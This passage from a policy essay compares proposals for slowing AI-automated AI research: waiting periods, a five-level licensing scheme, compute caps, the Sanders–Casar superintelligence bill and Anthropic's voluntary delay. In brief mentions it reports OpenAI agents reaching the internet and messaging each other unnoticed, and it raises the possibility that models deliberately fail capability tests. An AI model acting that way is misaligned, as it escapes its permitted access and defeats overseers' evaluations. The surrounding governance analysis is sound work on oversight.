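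In the invented case, one cycle of searching and training takes 21 weeks and brings a year's progress. If all research stopped during the wait, the pace would fall as follows:

| Wait before research use | Weeks per cycle | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 2.5 times |
| 14 days | 23 | 2.3 times |
| 60 days | 30 | 1.8 times |
| 90 days | 34 | 1.5 times |

The real effect would be smaller, because the rule restricts only the new model. The company could continue its research with agents running on Model A, which could finish another eight-week (56-day) search before a 60-day wait was over. They might find less this time, since they have already used up the easy improvements.

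### Permission by degree of automation

A commentary from the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*, republished by Huxiu as *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), argues that OpenAI and Anthropic start from a model's abilities and catastrophic risks and pay too little attention to the loop of AI building AI. It proposes five levels, which are not Chinese government policy.

| Level | What the AI does | What the company needs |
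|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Restricted resources and outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; the tightest security and joint international evaluation for any experiment |

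Four "gates" go with the levels. They restrict an AI system's permission to modify itself or do original research, control its access to important resources, prevent any single system from handling every step from proposal to evaluation, and require a person to approve major changes. The commentary also proposes matching liability insurance to the level.

The eight-week search by Model A's agents reaches at least level 3, because the agents proposed the methods. It reaches level 4 if they carried out "most" of the process, which depends on what one counts. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August, so the company was not at level 4 by that measure, but a single project could have been. If the scheme counted by company, a developer could hide one fully automated project among many ordinary ones. Counting by project seems better, although companies would then argue about where a project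 begins.

IST is working on the same problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because a model that is harmless in one can be risky in another.

### A cap on research compute

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach capability thresholds. A cap doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is, and a company could still serve as many customers as it liked.

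The cap would have to be tight to slow progress much. By Greenblatt's equation, halving the pace of algorithmic progress with effective labour unchanged would require cutting research compute to about 21% of its former level. The other exponents Greenblatt finds plausible give figures from 10% to 37%. The cap would slow progress more if it also counted the chips that research agents run on, because it would restrict their labour as well as their experiments. If agents did all the research, halving both their labour and the compute for experiments would halve the pace.

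A cap also weakens the feedback loop, because in the earlier example with β at 0.7, progress kept speeding up only if research compute grew with the agents' labour. This is perhaps the best argument for a cap, and Tadepalli's finding about research compute supports it. The main practical difficulty is that companies could book the cost of running research agents as customer service.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

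Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident.

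The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a system that outperforms humans cognitively in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A summary from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), set a lower threshold, under which a system only had to match people across a broad range of tasks. The two thresholds could be several generations of models apart.

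The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 operations or more. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place, a company would need a charter from it to build or sell such systems. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

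The provision most relevant to automated research is a separate ban on systems with "precursor" traits, which the bill describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, identifies six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and modifying one's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, whether inside or outside a company. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties would also cover reckless violations.

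Reason argues that this would outlaw today's frontier models, because the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That seems right as a literal reading, and the sponsors may not mind. But it undermines the later part of their plan, because a company could apply for a charter after the pause but still couldn't build a model as good at AI research as the ones it had before.

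A ban on possession also discourages testing, because the company that made Model B might produce evidence for its own prosecution by measuring how much the model speeds up research. The recklessness standard helps a little, since refusing to test an obviously strong model may itself be reckless. A grace period for companies to report a trait and remove it without penalty would help more, and the new department would already supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

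In November, a day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later called a "skinny bill" against it an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, so the narrower ban would probably have to use the first precursor trait as its definition or write a new one.

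### How each restriction would end

The proposals say much more about when a restriction starts than about when it stops.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Power over the work | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Planned release | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | None | The evaluation or the deadline |
| Anthropic's June framework | A deployment fails its tests | The government | Block or reverse the deployment | Presumably, passing the tests |
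| Amodei's speed limit | A significantly more capable model | An agency | Keep the model out of capabilities research | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides |
| Five-level scheme | Degree of automation | A licensing body, not named | Refuse a licence, or forbid unsupervised work | Returning steps to people |
| Research-compute cap | Research chips above a limit | A regulator | Stop the excess experiments | Not fixed |
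| Casar's narrower ban | Recursive self-improvement | Congress | Ban it | "Better control" of the situation |
| Sanders and Casar bill | 10^25 operations, a precursor trait, or superintelligence | Congress, then the new department | Pause, refuse a charter, prosecute | For the pause, a staffed department with clear rules; for superintelligence, none |

Stan reports that the pause would last until the department was "fully staffed". Few departments ever meet that condition if it is read strictly. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by rushing out thin rules, whether or not AI had become safer. A better exit condition would specify what companies must be able to show, with a date by which Congress has to vote again.

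Under the five-level scheme, a company can lower its own level by handing steps back to people. Having a person sign off on what the agents proposed shouldn't be enough to lower the level.

### Three things a licence could control

These proposals seek to control three different things: what a model can do, as with the precursor trait; who proposes, tests and approves changes in the research loop, as in the Chinese scheme; and how much research compute a company uses, as in Lifland's cap. The three approaches would lead to different decisions in familiar cases.

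| Case | Ability: the precursor trait | Loop: the five levels | Research compute: a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer has a Model A agent write some code | Covered | Level 1, no limits | Hardly counts |
| A program tunes training settings against a fixed score | Unclear | Level 2, isolation and logs | Counts in full |
| Model A's agents find the methods for Model B | Covered | Level 3 or 4 | Counts in full |
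| Model B only answers customers' questions | Covered | Not covered | Doesn't count |

A rule based on what a model can do covers too much. It would make the engineer's coding help illegal because the same model could run a whole search, even if nobody asks it to. It would also make Model B illegal as a customer-service assistant. But it is the only one of the three rules that covers the case where a thief or careless buyer uses a harmless assistant for research.

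The tuning program is harder to classify because it has no general intelligence but automates a step of AI research, and the trait's definition doesn't specify how many steps a system must automate to qualify. The Chinese scheme handles simple tuning sensibly but could put powerful systems at too low a level. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve generates candidate algorithms, keeps those that score best, and has improved AI training, chip design and data-centre scheduling. People write the scoring function, so AlphaEvolve appears to be level 2, however large the gains it finds.

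A compute cap applies equally to a wasteful tuning program and a highly productive search if they use the same number of chips. It also misses large gains from small experiments, the kind of gains better research agents would be good at finding.

A licence could combine two of these, applying when agents both propose and test changes to a frontier model and the project uses more than a set amount of research compute. Ordinary coding help and a university's small experiments would fall outside it. If Model A's search were large enough, it would need a licence before it began rather than after Model B existed. The strictness of the conditions could then depend on ability tests. AlphaEvolve would still be a borderline case, because it is debatable whether a system that mutates algorithms "proposes" anything.

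### What Anthropic has done without a law

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security for the model's weights than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

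The AI Futures Project modelled the effect and found that postponing training delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of postponement. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

This is because research continues in the meantime. If methods improve sixfold a year, six more weeks of research make the same number of operations about 23% more effective, so the January run starts later but with better methods. Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things, since a six-week delay can lose a company a good part of its lead over a rival while barely changing the date at which somebody builds a dangerous model. The delay may still have been worthwhile if Anthropic used the time to secure its weights, even if that date did not change.

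Anthropic is also trying a short version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project expects this wait to have a greater effect than the six-week delay if it applies throughout the period of rapid progress, because the company would wait again for every new model.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
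|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its model in small steps might never have to wait.

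Like the company thresholds, voluntary restraint leaves the company to judge itself, and Anthropic can end the experiment when it likes. Sanders's office cites Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, which the company has since dropped. Casar says that no other industry works by relying on its own tolerance for risk. But Anthropic is at least acting by delaying, and RogerDearnaley notes in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may set back its capabilities work by more than the length of the delay. Investors seemed unworried. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day.

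### Foreign competition

Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

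Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60 to 90-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which is within that lead. By the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work, the wait would have used up most of a six-month lead. A pause that lasts until a new cabinet department is running would probably exceed six months before the department had written its first rule.

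Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China whatever it does at home. Lifland would pause AI research now, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American developers resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead.

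The main disagreement is over whether a unilateral pause would persuade China or simply help it, and nobody has good evidence on this. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. The Sanders and Casar bill would require the new department to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would not depend on reaching one.

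### Large firms, safety research and enforcement

Licensing could also entrench the largest companies. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up enters the frontier. If meeting the requirements cost a hypothetical $2 million, the $14 million price of a 10^25 run would rise by a seventh, which a company like Anthropic would hardly notice. Khan responds that the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. With only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

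A regulator that keeps updating its rules is also open to influence from the companies that understand the technology best. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would reduce this risk, but OpenAI's blueprint includes neither. The risk is smaller under the Sanders and Casar bill, because a ban on possessing today's strongest models would hurt the leading companies most.

Bans could also stop useful safety research. The first precursor trait covers all AI research, so a system that could greatly speed up work on model honesty would be banned along with one that looked for faster training methods. Agents have already beaten experienced researchers at reducing some well-defined failures in small models. Amodei's speed limit restricts only capabilities research, so Model B could begin safety work on its first day. The boundary between safety and capabilities research will be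 hard to police, because a better reward signal may make a model both more honest and more capable. Lifland doubts that AI-assisted safety research will solve the alignment of superintelligence within a year or two. If he is right, a ban would sacrifice less safety progress than its critics think, but safety researchers would also need a much longer pause.

Finally, these rules are of little use unless someone can check whether companies obey them. Inside the United States, a waiting period is fairly easy to check, because an embedded evaluator could compare the company's computing logs with the date training ended. Licensing based on how the research loop is arranged requires more trust, since the evaluator has to find out who actually proposed an experiment. A rule based on abilities relies on tests that a model may recognise and deliberately fail.

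Evaluators are unlikely to get that kind of access to foreign companies soon. In a paper summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND, an American research organisation, urges the United States to get a clearer view of the computing power behind AI at home and abroad and to build technology for verifying possible agreements. Large clusters of chips are harder to hide than a decision about who approves an experiment, so an international deal would probably have to start with compute, despite the weaknesses of compute thresholds.
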